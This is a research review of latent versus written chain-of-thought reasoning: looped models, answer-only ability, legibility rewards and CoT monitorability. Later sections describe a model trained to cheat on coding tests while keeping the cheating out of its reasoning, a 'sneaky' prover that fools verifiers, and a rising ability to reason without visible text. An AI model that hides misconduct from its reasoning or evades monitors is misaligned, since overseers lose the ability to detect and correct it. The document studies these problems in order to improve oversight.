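In *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, Xu and Sato (2025) show that reasoning without text should take fewer steps when parts of a problem can be solved at the same time. To add 16 numbers, a model that writes one result at a time needs 15 steps. A large enough looped model can add all the pairs at once, then pair up the 8 results, and finish in 4 rounds. Written reasoning has the advantage on problems that require randomness. Because a model can draw its tokens at random, it can estimate how many solutions a problem has even when an exact count is infeasible.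 The latent models in Xu and Sato's proof use no randomness, but some newer ones do.

Until recently, latent methods were faster than written reasoning but less accurate. In *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) trained models of three sizes on the same 385,000 math problems. Their looped method puts 150 blank positions between the question and the answer and runs the model over them repeatedly. During training, each position has to predict one token of a written solution. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems each method solved. The "earlier latent method" is CODI with an addition called SIM-CoT. Like Coconut, it produces its vectors one after another.

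| Method | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering at once | 19.1% | 28.8% | 38.3% |
| Written reasoning | 42.7% | 58.4% | 71.5% |
| Earlier latent method | 42.6% | 56.1% | 62.3% |
| Looped method | 44.1% | 57.3% | 70.0% |

The earlier method matched written reasoning in the smallest model but fell 9 points behind it in the largest. The looped method stayed within 1.5 points of written reasoning at every model size. In the largest model, it finished the reasoning phase 2.5 times as fast as written reasoning when the written solutions were bare equations, and 6.9 times as fast when they were full sentences. On three other sets of math problems, it did slightly better than written reasoning on average (63.9% against 62.1%).

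Words still played a large part in this success. Without the written solutions as training targets, the looped model solved 63.3% of the problems instead of 70.0%. When Fan and colleagues passed its finished vectors through the layer that normally chooses tokens, the top choice matched the written solution 71% of the time. The model had learned to produce something close to a chain of thought all at once. It isn't clear how well the method would work on skills that nobody can write down.

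Grau García, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for programming in *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops*. A model with 1.7 billion parameters refined 64 vectors in two loops before writing its code. It averaged 63.6% on four benchmarks, against 63.2% for the same model trained to reason in text, and reached the first token of its answer about 36 times sooner. A copy trained to answer without any reasoning scored 62.7%, so written reasoning added only half a point on these tasks, and matching it is weak evidence about harder ones. More loops didn't reliably help. In a simpler variant, the average fell from 63.1% with two loops to 61.7% with eight.

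A fixed number of loops can't replace a chain of thought that has to keep growing. Theorems by He and colleagues cover latent steps as well as ordinary forward passes, so a model that always loops six times will fail on long enough versions of the shuffling task, however it was trained. This weakness doesn't show up on GSM8K because 99% of its solutions have six steps or fewer.

Models can also combine written reasoning with looped computation. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) compared models with and without one extra loop, and with and without written reasoning, on reasoning-heavy benchmarks. Using both raised scores by more than the sum of the separate gains. The paper attributes this to the text breaking a problem into steps while the loop improves the computation within each step.

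## Does training on written reasoning weaken the abilities underneath?

A model that can write out its steps needs to compute less in its activations. Training that keeps rewarding written steps might therefore weaken its nonverbal skills, and asking for an immediate answer would not restore them. The evidence so far shows no such loss, but there is little of it. The most relevant measurements cover addition in one small model, and they began after the model had already learned from written reasoning.

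### The experiment that would settle it

Researchers would start from a base model, which has been trained only to predict text, and train two copies of it on the same problems. One copy would learn to write out each solution before the answer, and the other would learn to give only the answer. The base model and both copies would then have to answer new questions immediately, without writing out a solution first.

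Suppose the base model answers 60% of the questions correctly. The table shows what different results for the two copies would suggest.

| Copy trained with written steps | Copy trained on answers alone | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | No loss |
| 50% | 50% | Forgetting that any further training would cause |
| 50% | 60% | A lasting loss caused by the written steps |
| 60% | 70% | No loss, but a missed chance to improve |
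| 70% | 60% | Written steps strengthened answer-only ability |

Without the base model's score, we couldn't tell whether the copy trained with steps suffered a lasting loss or only missed a chance to improve, because it scores 10 points below the other copy in both cases.

Training on written steps might strengthen a model's ability to answer without writing them. The largest looped model that Fan, Svete and Lee trained wrote nothing before its answer, yet it did better when trained on written solutions than when trained without them. Training on text can evidently improve the computation a network does without text, at least when the network has extra loops to compute in.

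Giving both copies equal training is hard because full solutions are longer than answers. If an answer takes 5 tokens and a full solution takes 200, then 10,000 problems give one copy 50,000 tokens to learn from and the other 2 million. To match that, the answer-trained copy would have to see every problem 40 times, or see 40 times as many problems, and either change could alter its score. A safer design trains two copies on answers, one with the same problems as the copy trained on written steps and the other with the same amount of computing. Evidence of a loss would be convincing if the copy trained on written steps scored lower than both of them and the base model.

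As a further control, another copy could learn to write about as much text without giving reasons, like the people in the vehicle experiment who only thought aloud.

Training with outcome reward needs a slightly different comparison, because the model has no solutions to imitate. One copy of the model could write before answering, the other would have to answer immediately, and both would get the same reward for a correct answer.

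The questions should include both tasks where words help, such as spotting contradictions, and tasks where they may not, such as judging strings from an artificial grammar. If training on written steps displaces nonverbal skill, the copy trained that way should show its largest drop in performance on the grammar tasks. An equal drop on all tasks would suggest a more general cause, such as a tendency to write before answering.

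That reluctance complicates any answer-only test. *Think or Not?* (2025) describes an attempt to get a model that handles images and text to skip its thinking on simple questions, but the model still wrote out its full reasoning. The paper concludes that deciding whether to think is a separate skill that a model has to learn through training. So a low answer-only score may mean the model didn't follow the instruction. Researchers can get around this by writing the first words of the answer themselves, so the model has to continue from there.

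Researchers could also train each copy on a few hundred answer-only examples. If the copy trained with steps caught up much faster than a model learning the task from scratch, it had probably kept the ability but stopped using it. Probes would help show whether the ability was lost or just unused.

Parts of this experiment have already been done. Fan, Svete and Lee trained models on the same math problems with and without written solutions, and Grau García, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues made a similar comparison for programming. But they compared scores from copies that each answered in the way they had been trained to. It would take little extra work to also test the copies trained to write out their reasoning when they have to answer immediately. Comparing those scores with the base model's would directly measure any lasting loss of ability.

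### Addition before and after reinforcement learning

Dalton's study of Olmo-3-7B follows part of this plan. The model's developers released a checkpoint from each of three stages of training: supervised fine-tuning on example responses, preference training (which teaches a model to favor the better of two responses), and outcome reward. All three stages included a lot of mathematics and reasoning. Dalton gave each checkpoint the same 384 sums, with and without written steps.

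| Checkpoint | Answer-only accuracy on problems it finished under both prompts | Answer-only accuracy on 290 shared problems |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 79.1% of 383 | 86.6% |
| After preference training | 83.3% of 312 | – |
| After outcome reward | 86.9% of 291 | 86.9% |

On the 290 sums that both the first and final checkpoints finished, the final checkpoint got one more right. The 8-point rise in answer-only scores in the middle column is misleading because each score leaves out the sums that the checkpoint didn't finish. The final checkpoint's score includes only 63 of the 128 six-digit sums, while the first's includes 127, so the final average comes from an easier set.

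Outcome reward therefore caused no visible loss on those sums, though a sample of 290 could easily miss a drop of two or three points. The comparison could also have missed a loss on the sums it excluded. The published percentages imply that the first checkpoint got only about 56% of its other 93 sums right when it had to answer at once. A weakened skill would probably show first on hard sums like these, but the comparison leaves out the final checkpoint's answers to them. It could have included them, because an answer-only test doesn't require the model to finish the written version.

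A large hidden loss is unlikely. When Dalton pooled the results from both prompts and counted every finished response, the final checkpoint scored 72.8% on six-digit sums, compared with 68.2% for the first.

A smaller test gives a faint hint of weakening. On 100 sums of two and four digits, the first checkpoint got 99% right with no reasoning and the final one 98%. But the typical probability that the model gave to the right answer, calculated from average log probabilities, fell from 86% to 68%. The study gives no margin of error for this drop, which a few sums could account for. The final checkpoint may also have put more probability on starting an explanation instead of answering directly.

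### What the probes can and can't show

Probes identified carries about as accurately after training with outcome reward as before it. At the end of the question, before the model had written anything, they identified the carry into a column 71% of the time in the first checkpoint and 74% in the final one, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. The two checkpoints were just as close for the carry out of a column.

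Dalton could not show that the model used those carries, so this is not good evidence that the computation survived. Pushing the activations in the probe's direction affected the answer no more than pushing them in random directions. A second method learned which part of the activations to swap between two sums, and selected about half of the activations at one layer. That swap rarely produced the predicted answer, and copying over all the activations for eight tokens never did. The carries could therefore have stayed readable while the model's method changed.

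Probes can also miss abilities that a model has. Dalton trained probes to find the digits of the answer, and they did slightly worse than always guessing the most common digit, although both checkpoints could answer most of the sums immediately. Perhaps the model works out some digits only when it is about to write them. So if a probe stopped finding a piece of information after training, that would be weak evidence that the model had lost the ability to work it out.

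### Better writing and more dependence on it

The clearest change was in the written solutions. Dalton had each checkpoint complete the same 100 sums twice, once from its own solutions and once from the other's. With the first checkpoint's solutions, the first checkpoint got 89 right and the final checkpoint got 91. With the final checkpoint's solutions, they got 96 and 95. Outcome reward seems to have taught the model to write more useful solutions, with no sign that it changed how well the model could use them.

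The final checkpoint also depended on some of what it wrote. In another experiment, Dalton blocked it from attending to a carry and the step that produced it. The digit in that column then changed more often than when a random pair of steps was blocked. The first checkpoint showed a similar but less certain effect, so the study does not establish that training increased the dependence. A model can also depend on its written steps when it has them and still be able to work without them.

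In these experiments, both checkpoints got nearly all of the 100 sums right with no reasoning, but only between 17% and 22% right when Dalton supplied the first two-thirds of a written solution and then asked for the answer. Dalton warns that this kind of drop doesn't mean the model has deleted an answer it had. Half-finished working can make the model more likely to output an intermediate number, even if its activations still contain the information needed for the right answer.

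Wrong solutions did similar damage. For 10 of the sums, both checkpoints could answer correctly without reasoning, but the first had written a solution that ended in a wrong answer. Given that solution, the first checkpoint repeated its mistake all 10 times and the final one did so 7 times. The text clearly interfered with an ability that both checkpoints still had, and the model showed no measurable lasting loss between them.

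### How far the addition results reach

Dalton tested one family of models at one size, almost entirely on addition. The training data and the training method both changed between checkpoints, so we can't tell from the study which one caused a difference.

The format of the sums also mattered. When Dalton put a vertical bar between the digits of each number, the first checkpoint scored 62.5% and the final one 56.3%. When the models had to write the digits of the answer from right to left, the first checkpoint scored 22.7% and the final one 56.9%. These figures combine both prompts and leave out unfinished responses, so they don't measure answer-only ability. But they show that the same training can look harmful or very helpful depending on the format, so testing with a single answer-only prompt could also mislead.

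Memorization is a smaller worry. The later training data contained 76 of the 98 different two-digit sums in the test, but only one of the four-digit sums and none of the six-digit ones. Some of the test sums may still have appeared in the model's original training data.

### Training with and without thinking

Recognizing what is in a picture is hard to capture in words, so it may be a better place to look for a loss. In *Think or Not Think*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) used outcome reward to train models to classify images. This worked much better than supervised fine-tuning, and the benefits carried over to other datasets. They then questioned whether this kind of training always needs explicit thinking.

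*Jigsaw-R1* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning with visual puzzles, also includes both an instruction to write out thinking before answering and an instruction to answer directly. According to the paper, earlier studies found that written reasoning helps models handle new tasks, but it may hurt on tasks that depend heavily on perception.

A comparison like this controls for the starting model, so it is stronger than a comparison of finished products. It still can't identify a lasting loss if each model answers only in the way it was trained to. Suppose the model trained with thinking scores 70% and the one trained without it scores 80%. The first model might process the picture just as well, but its written reasoning might then lead it away from the right answer, which would be interference. It might have learned less from each reward, because a long text contains more possible causes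 of a success or failure. Or the training might have damaged a visual skill it had before.

To help find the cause of the gap, researchers could test the model trained with thinking while leaving its thinking section empty. If it scored 80%, its visual skill would match the other model's, and the written thinking would explain the gap. If it stayed at 70%, the training itself would be the likelier cause, and the model's score before training would show whether it had lost an ability or failed to gain one.

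*Think or Not?* tested Qwen-2.5-VL-3B, a small model that takes images and text, on a task called AITZ. It found that 52.1% of answers were correct with or without thinking and another 14.5% were correct only without it. Some answers would change between any two setups, and thinking will also have corrected some that were wrong without it, so the 14.5% shows net harm only if it exceeds the share that were correct only with thinking. The result concerns whether the model needs to think on every question, and is little evidence of what training did to its visual skill.

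### Reasoning models and simple arithmetic

If training on written reasoning damages basic skills, reasoning models might do worse at simple arithmetic than related models without that training. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested 53 models, including several from Microsoft's Phi family, on 14 tasks such as adding, sorting and finding a median. It used newly generated problems so that models couldn't have memorized the answers.

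| Model | Billions of parameters | Accuracy | Average tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 14 | 78.9% | 379 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 | 72.2% | 6,066 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 | 69.5% | 6,781 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 | 54.6% | 292 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 3.8 | 70.2% | 3,172 |

The two large reasoning models scored 7 and 9 points lower than Phi-4 while writing at least 16 times as much, but the small reasoning model scored almost 16 points higher than Phi-4-mini. If reasoning training regularly damaged arithmetic, the small model should have done worse too. Perhaps Phi-4 was already good enough that extra writing mostly gave it more chances to make a mistake, while Phi-4-mini had more room to improve.

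Even the losses in the large models don't show that any nonverbal ability got worse. All five models could write as much as they liked, so their scores depend both on what they can compute in a single forward pass and on how well they use the text they write. Many of the problems are also hard to solve in one pass. The lists held up to 64 numbers between −1,000 and 1,000, and adding up such a list is easier with written running totals.

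Phi-4-reasoning-plus was also worse at following instructions, scoring 89% compared with 97% for Phi-4. The prompt told models to put their final answer in a box for a program to extract. The program could also look elsewhere in the response, but some of the plus version's errors may still come from how it presented its answers. Phi-4-reasoning scored 96% for following instructions, so this explains its lower accuracy less well.

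Limiting the length of the reasoning doesn't make this an answer-only test either. Srivastava and colleagues report that reasoning models' accuracy fell from 72% to 44% when the models were limited to 1,024 tokens. A model that hits the limit may never reach an answer, or may have to answer partway through its working, where Olmo did so badly. To find out whether Phi-4-reasoning has become worse at mental arithmetic, researchers would have to make it and Phi-4 answer immediately, on sums short enough that both could get some right.

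### Answer-only ability is rising across generations

Newer generations of models are better at solving problems without written reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), a study at OpenAI, found that this ability improves as the base model gets better at predicting text, and that some changes to the network's architecture also improve it.

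The usual measure of prediction is perplexity. Suppose a text has *N* tokens and the model gave the token that actually came next, at each position *i*, a probability of *p*ᵢ. Then:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, the same as if it were choosing blindly among eight tokens. Lower perplexity is better. It is probably linked to answer-only ability because people often write down a result without the working. A receipt, for example, goes straight from the prices to the total, so a model has to do the addition in its activations to predict the total.

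Pachocki and colleagues highlight that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it writes in its chain of thought, as can training on text that other models have generated. That finding matters for whether overseers can trust the chain of thought, but it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning makes a model better or worse at answering without one.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, brings together evidence on the same trend. The post concludes that the perplexity of a base model strongly predicts how well the finished model will do without a chain of thought. It expresses that ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can manage, measured by how long the task takes a person. It also suggests that looped architectures, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses, can raise the ability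 further.

*Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (Barlark, 2026), an AI-written summary, gives some of the post's figures. It puts an internal OpenAI model's horizon without visible reasoning at 25 minutes (range 15 to 50) and projects that the trend would reach an hour in 2027. On one benchmark, GPT-6 Astra scored about 6.6 standard deviations above the level predicted from earlier models. These numbers are second-hand and the range is wide, but the direction agrees with OpenAI's findings.

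### Why the trend doesn't rule out a loss

Finished models have been trained heavily on written reasoning, and they are still getting better at working without writing out their reasoning. This is strong evidence that such training doesn't eliminate nonverbal ability, but much weaker evidence that it causes no loss at all.

Suppose a base model can do 10-minute tasks without writing, and training on written reasoning cuts this to 8 minutes. The next base model starts at 20 minutes and ends at 14. A comparison of only the finished models would show an improvement from 8 minutes to 14, even though training removed 20% of the first model's ability and 30% of the second's. The correlation with perplexity also wouldn't reveal the problem. If training lowered every model's result by the same amount, all the points on the graph would move down together, and the slope and correlation wouldn't change.

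An overall horizon could also hide a loss on particular kinds of task. The human experiments and the prompting results both suggest that verbalizing most harms skills that are hard to describe. If the horizon is measured mainly on mathematics and programming tasks, a model could get worse at matching faces or judging unfamiliar strings while its horizon kept growing.

According to Barlark, the analysis left out any Claude model that reasoned on more than 10% of the questions when it was supposed to answer immediately. If a remaining model reasoned on a question, its answer counted as wrong. Training may have had the most effect on models that can't stop verbalizing, so leaving them out could hide a loss of ability. Marking reasoned answers wrong could overstate a loss, because a model that breaks the rule may still be able to solve the problem silently.

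draganover asks all the leading AI companies to publish how their base models' perplexities relate to the finished models' answer-only horizons. Publishing the base models' own answer-only horizons as well would be more useful for detecting a loss, since each company could then compare the same network before and after its training on written reasoning. The two tests would need the same worked examples in the prompt, because a base model has not learned to follow instructions and might otherwise fail for that reason alone. A drop would still leave open whether the written steps caused it, and only a second copy trained without them could answer that.

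## What does it cost to reward reasoning for being readable?

Outcome reward leaves a model free to word its reasoning in any way that leads to correct answers. Developers who want others to be able to follow the text can add a second reward for its legibility, which is how easily a person or another model can follow it:

total reward = reward for a correct answer + *w* × reward for readable wording

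The weight *w* sets how much readability counts. Suppose a model gets 80% of its answers right when it mixes languages, with 70% of its words in English, and 75% right when it writes only in English. A correct answer earns 1 point, and the readability reward is the share of English words, multiplied by *w*. With *w* = 1, mixing earns an average of 0.80 + 0.70 = 1.50 points and English alone earns 0.75 + 1.00 = 1.75, so training favors the less accurate style. With *w* = 0.1, the averages are 0.87 and 0.85, so training favors mixing. If English-only reasoning were just as accurate, the two rewards would not conflict at any weight.

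Readability can also become the only thing training rewards when a problem is too hard for the model. The method in *DeepSeek-R1* samples 16 responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all 16 answers are wrong, they get the same correctness reward, so training reinforces the more readable wrong responses.

### Keeping to one language

DeepSeek-AI tested its language reward by training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The model increasingly mixed languages as training went on without the reward, but its language stayed consistent with the reward. The reward left mathematics performance about the same and made coding performance slightly worse. DeepSeek-AI accepted the loss because people prefer readable text. A small drop in one comparison could be chance, and the effect on the full-sized R1 may differ.

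*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) found a larger loss without any training. When QwQ-32B-Preview, an Alibaba reasoning model, had to write only in Chinese for questions in Chinese, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 5.6 percentage points. This loss is interference, because the model's weights did not change. A language reward may lower accuracy less, because a model that trains with one can practice working in a single language.

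But the same paper found signs that switching languages hurt performance on a set of problems from China's college entrance exam. It concludes that QwQ switches at the wrong moments, and that a probe trained to choose better moments improved accuracy.

Models also mix languages more on harder problems, according to *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025). Mixing may help with difficult reasoning, or models may be less able to keep to one language when a problem is hard. *x1* (2026) weakly supports the first explanation. On two sets of translated math problems, responses in which mixing had increased showed a larger net benefit than those in which it had decreased, but by only 0.05 and 0.74 percentage points.

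*Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) gives the second reading some support. It tested two small reasoning models that could think in any language but had to answer in the one requested. On the hardest problems, one model's compliance with the requested answer language fell below 90% in six of eight languages, and the other's did in seven. Answering in the wrong language doesn't help anyone, so at least some of the mixing looks like a mistake.

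### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Text in perfect English can still be hard to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school math problems. When they rewarded it only for correct answers, its solutions grew longer, began to include several ways of solving each problem, and eventually became mostly unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

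To keep solutions checkable, the researchers set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The verifier learned to score solutions by how likely they were to be correct. The prover then learned to convince the verifier with correct solutions in a "helpful" role and with wrong ones in a "sneaky" role. The next round's verifier also trained on those solutions, which made it harder to fool.

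After training, the prover solved substantially more problems than before, and people could judge its helpful solutions just as well as the ones it had written before training. But it solved fewer problems than the copy trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall the legibility tax.

Much of the tax comes from how the researchers combined the two goals. In the helpful role, a solution that scored above the verifier's average for that problem was rewarded by the difference if it was correct and penalized by the same amount if it was wrong. Any solution that scored below average got −1, even if it was correct. A correct solution just below average therefore got a lower reward than a wrong one 0.1 above average, which got −0.1. The researchers chose this rule because training worked less well when they put correctness first. The helpful and sneaky roles also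 shared one set of weights, and the researchers suspect that this is why the helpful role's accuracy dropped towards the end of each round.

The size of the verifier also mattered. Training worked when the verifier's pretraining had used about a thousandth as much compute as the prover's. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak, hard-to-read solutions. With a verifier as large as the prover, accuracy was high but legibility was poor, perhaps because a verifier of that size can follow solutions that people can't.

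Kirchner and colleagues think their estimate of the legibility tax may be too high, because the same text had to serve as both the model's reasoning and the readable proof. One model could instead reason in whatever way worked best, and a second could turn the result into a readable proof. Kim and Lee (2026) propose this approach in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They train a solver only to be correct, then freeze it and train a "translator" to rewrite its solutions in a form a weaker model can check, without changing the answers.

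The solver can't lose accuracy this way, because nobody trains it to be readable. The drawback is that a checkable proof can show that an answer is right without showing how the solver found it. That is fine for a math problem but less useful to someone looking for signs of misconduct in the original reasoning.

### Do models need unreadable reasoning?

A readability reward would hurt performance if models reasoned better in wording that people can't follow. Leading models sometimes produce such wording. *open weight training practices and implications for cot*, a review of how developers train open models, mentions gibberish in the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* reports that this behavior is hard to reproduce in open models, where outsiders could study it, and that AI judges can be unreliable at detecting it.

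The best-known evidence from an open model turned out to be misleading. The researcher Jozdien had reported that R1's reasoning was often illegible. In *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with the same code but used a different company, Novita, to run the model. R1 answered 100 graduate-level science questions three times each, and GPT-4o rated how illegible its reasoning was.

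| Company running R1 | Average illegibility | Share rated 7 or higher | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (original experiment) | 4.3 | 20% | 37% | 40% |
| Novita (repeat) | 2.3 | 0% | 41% | 29% |

The remaining answers were partially correct. The difference was largest on questions where the original reasoning had averaged 7 or higher. On those questions, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% in the repeat. The most likely explanation is that Targon's setup damaged the model, making its reasoning less readable and less accurate. Jozdien found the argument convincing and agreed that the evidence did not support some of the paper's claims.

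Jozdien also fairly pointed out that the comparison leaves open the possibility that illegible text might be better than no text at that point, even if readable text would be better still. In Jozdien's earlier sample of 100 responses to each of 100 questions, more legible reasoning was not more accurate overall, though it did better on some questions and worse on others.

Readers of *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought* disagree in a similar way about o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. One commenter compares its odd wording to personal shorthand, which drifts because nothing rewards the writer for staying understandable. Another argues that training and commercial pressure should both work against the shorthand if it is less efficient than English. Both sides have so far relied more on argument than on measurement.

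*Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* tried to produce useful illegible reasoning by rewarding a small model for solving math problems with reasoning that did not look like mathematics or English to an AI judge. One run lasted about 4,000 steps and generated roughly a billion tokens. Against a weak judge, the model learned to write a long stretch of nonsense and then reason normally. Against a stricter judge, its reasoning became nonsense, and its accuracy stayed far below what it achieved with readable text.

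Models this small may be unable to invent a private language, as both the author and a commenter point out. The result still suggests that training doesn't easily produce one. Models start out reasoning in readable text because they learned to reason from text that people wrote.

If more capable models naturally reason less readably, the trade-off for making their reasoning readable might worsen over time. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested for this tendency in 12 open models. They gave two small models progressively longer opening portions of a stronger model's reasoning and had them finish the problem each time. They rated the reasoning as more useful the better the small models did on average.

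Accuracy and usefulness had a correlation of −0.35, which could easily be chance with only 12 models. GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, was the most accurate but among the least useful to the small models. Kimi-K2-Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the most useful and among the four most accurate, but also one of the wordiest. Models with short reasoning generally helped the small models less, which suggests that models may have to write more, rather than be less accurate, to be easy to follow.

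### When correct answers are the only reward

Reasoning sometimes becomes easier to oversee without being rewarded for it. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) studied when this happens in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*. Monitorability is how well an overseer can infer properties of a model's behavior from what the overseer can observe. It differs from legibility because a clearly written chain of thought can leave out what an overseer needs to know.

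Their main test puts a hint in the prompt and has another AI model, the monitor, read the chain of thought for signs that the hint influenced the answer. The score is the fraction of influenced answers that the monitor detects, multiplied by the fraction of uninfluenced answers that it correctly identifies. A monitor that gets 80% of the influenced answers and 75% of the uninfluenced ones right scores 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60.

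Xiong and colleagues trained two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with rewards for correct answers and the right format. The training data covered mathematics, code, science or instruction following, alone or in combination. The table shows averages across both models and several tests. The first column of figures gives the best improvement over the original model in the first 300 training steps, and the second gives the further change by step 800.

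| Training data | Steps 0–300 | Steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All four | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| All except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gains are slightly overstated, since picking the best of several checkpoints also selects for lucky fluctuations. The differences between kinds of training data are more informative. Training on science made Qwen3-4B slightly less monitorable on science questions and much less monitorable on code. Instruction-following data helped even when it came last. After 600 steps on the other three kinds and 600 more on instruction following, both models reached their highest scores, 0.64 for Qwen3-4B and 0.57 for the smaller model. However, these runs were longer than the others, which ended after 800 steps.

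Models did not reliably become more monitorable as they became more capable. In mathematics, capability and monitorability moved in the same direction in the smaller model but in opposite directions in Qwen3-4B. Training the smaller model only on instruction following made its reasoning more monitorable, but its overall performance dropped substantially. The clearer reasoning may not have caused that drop, because the training also left out mathematics, code and science.

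Longer reasoning didn't produce the gains either. When the researchers trained the smaller model on mathematics and raised its response limit from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, its average monitorability score fell from 0.36 to 0.29, while its accuracy rose slightly. Training on hard problems led to a score of 0.21, compared with 0.39 for easy ones. The model rarely solved the hard problems, so it had few successes to learn from.

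The gains may partly reflect how the test works. Models with higher scores attended more to the prompt, and often attended less to their reasoning when producing answers. Since the hints are in the prompt, a model could mention them more often without depending more on what it writes. Xiong and colleagues therefore ran a second test, changing the conclusion of the reasoning and checking whether the answer changed too. The two tests gave largely similar results for Qwen3-4B. For the smaller model, the results were similar in mathematics but not consistently elsewhere.

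### A reward for informative reasoning

If outcome reward makes reasoning more monitorable only some of the time, developers could train for monitorability directly. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) do this by rewarding a chain of thought for how much it reveals about the output that follows. Their method doesn't use a monitor or specify what kind of misconduct to look for.

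Their measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a model's chain of thought either describes cheating on a coding test or doesn't, and its code either cheats or doesn't. If all four combinations are equally common, an overseer learns nothing about the code from reading the reasoning, and the mutual information is 0 bits. If half the responses describe cheating and cheat, and the other half do neither, the overseer can tell from the reasoning whether the code cheats, and the mutual information is 1 bit.

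To estimate this during training, the researchers sample *n* responses to the same prompt *x*. Response *i* consists of a chain of thought *z*ᵢ and an output *o*ᵢ that is *L*ᵢ tokens long. Its reward is:

*r*ᵢ = (1/*L*ᵢ) × [ln *p*(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ᵢ) − ln((1/*n*) × Σₖ *p*(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ₖ))]

The first logarithm uses the probability of the output after the model's own chain of thought for it. The second uses the average probability of the same output after each of the *n* chains. Suppose the output has a probability of 0.7 after its own chain and 0.1 after each of the other three. The average is 0.25, so the difference is ln(0.7/0.25), or about 1.03. Dividing by the length keeps long outputs from dominating, so a two-token output would earn about 0.51. If the output were equally likely after all four chains, the reward would be 0, because it wouldn't matter which chain the model had written.

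A model could raise its average reward by making its clearest reasoning even clearer and leaving the rest obscure. Anwar and colleagues prevent this by capping the top quarter of rewards. For example, if the rewards are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.5 and the cap is 0.5, the 1.5 counts as 0.5, so the model gains nothing by raising it further.

A second safeguard deals with private codes. A model that always cheats after promising not to, and never cheats after saying it will, also has 1 bit of mutual information, but its reasoning would mislead anyone who took it literally. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, an earlier paper on the same measure, shows that some mutual information is necessary but not sufficient for monitoring.

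The researchers therefore limit how far the trained model's outputs can depart from the original model's after the same chain of thought. If *q* is the original probability of each possible output and *p* the new one, the departure is:

χ² = Σ (*p* − *q*)² / *q*

Suppose that, after a certain chain of thought, the original model writes honest code 80% of the time and cheats 20% of the time. If training changes this to 60% and 40%, the departure is 0.04/0.8 + 0.04/0.2 = 0.25. That is within 0.4, one of the limits tested, but a change to 50% and 50% would give 0.56, which exceeds it. The model can still change which chains of thought it writes, so it can become more informative either by admitting to cheating or by planning and writing honest code.

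#### What the training achieved

In one experiment, the researchers first trained GPT-OSS-120B to shorten its reasoning, which made the reasoning less complete and lowered the model's accuracy. They then trained it with the new objective, which included no reward for correct answers. On graduate-level science questions, this recovered 56% of the loss in an AI judge's rating of the reasoning and kept 80% of the token savings. On AIME competition problems, it recovered only 24% of the loss in rating. The size of these gains is hard to check, because an appendix gives the retrained model a lower rating on the science questions (3.47 out of 4) than the main text gives the model before retraining (3.48).

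Accuracy held up well. The table shows results for the looser of two budgets.

| GPT-OSS-120B | Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.4% | 78.6% | 77.9% |
| Original, then new objective | 49.6% | 79.0% | 80.8% |
| Shortened | 44.3% | 75.5% | 58.8% |
| Shortened, then new objective | 46.6% | 76.7% | 64.2% |

The original model's scores changed little, and AIME had only 60 problems, so the new objective seems to have neither helped nor harmed it. The shortened model improved on all three tests, but it had also started writing more again.

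A second experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to cheat on coding tests and keep its cheating out of its reasoning. The new objective cut cheating from 86% of responses to 27% and raised the share of correct programs from 11% to 49%. A monitor caught 37% of the remaining cheating, up from 1%, while its false-alarm rate rose only from 3% to 4%. Without the limit on changed outputs, the monitor caught 55%, but its false-alarm rate rose to 20% and only 21% of programs were correct. These results varied a lot between runs.

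The researchers then had the cheating model write code from the retrained model's reasoning. It got 48% of the programs right, compared with 12% when it used its own reasoning. So the cheating model could already write correct code when given a suitable plan, and the new training mostly changed which plans the model wrote.

The objective also worked on a model without any induced fault. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, one monitor used partial reasoning to predict whether the model's answer would be unsafe. Its accuracy, with safe and unsafe answers weighted equally, rose from 61% to 70%. A probe on the model's activations improved from 71% to 80%, so the relevant information also became easier to find in the activations.

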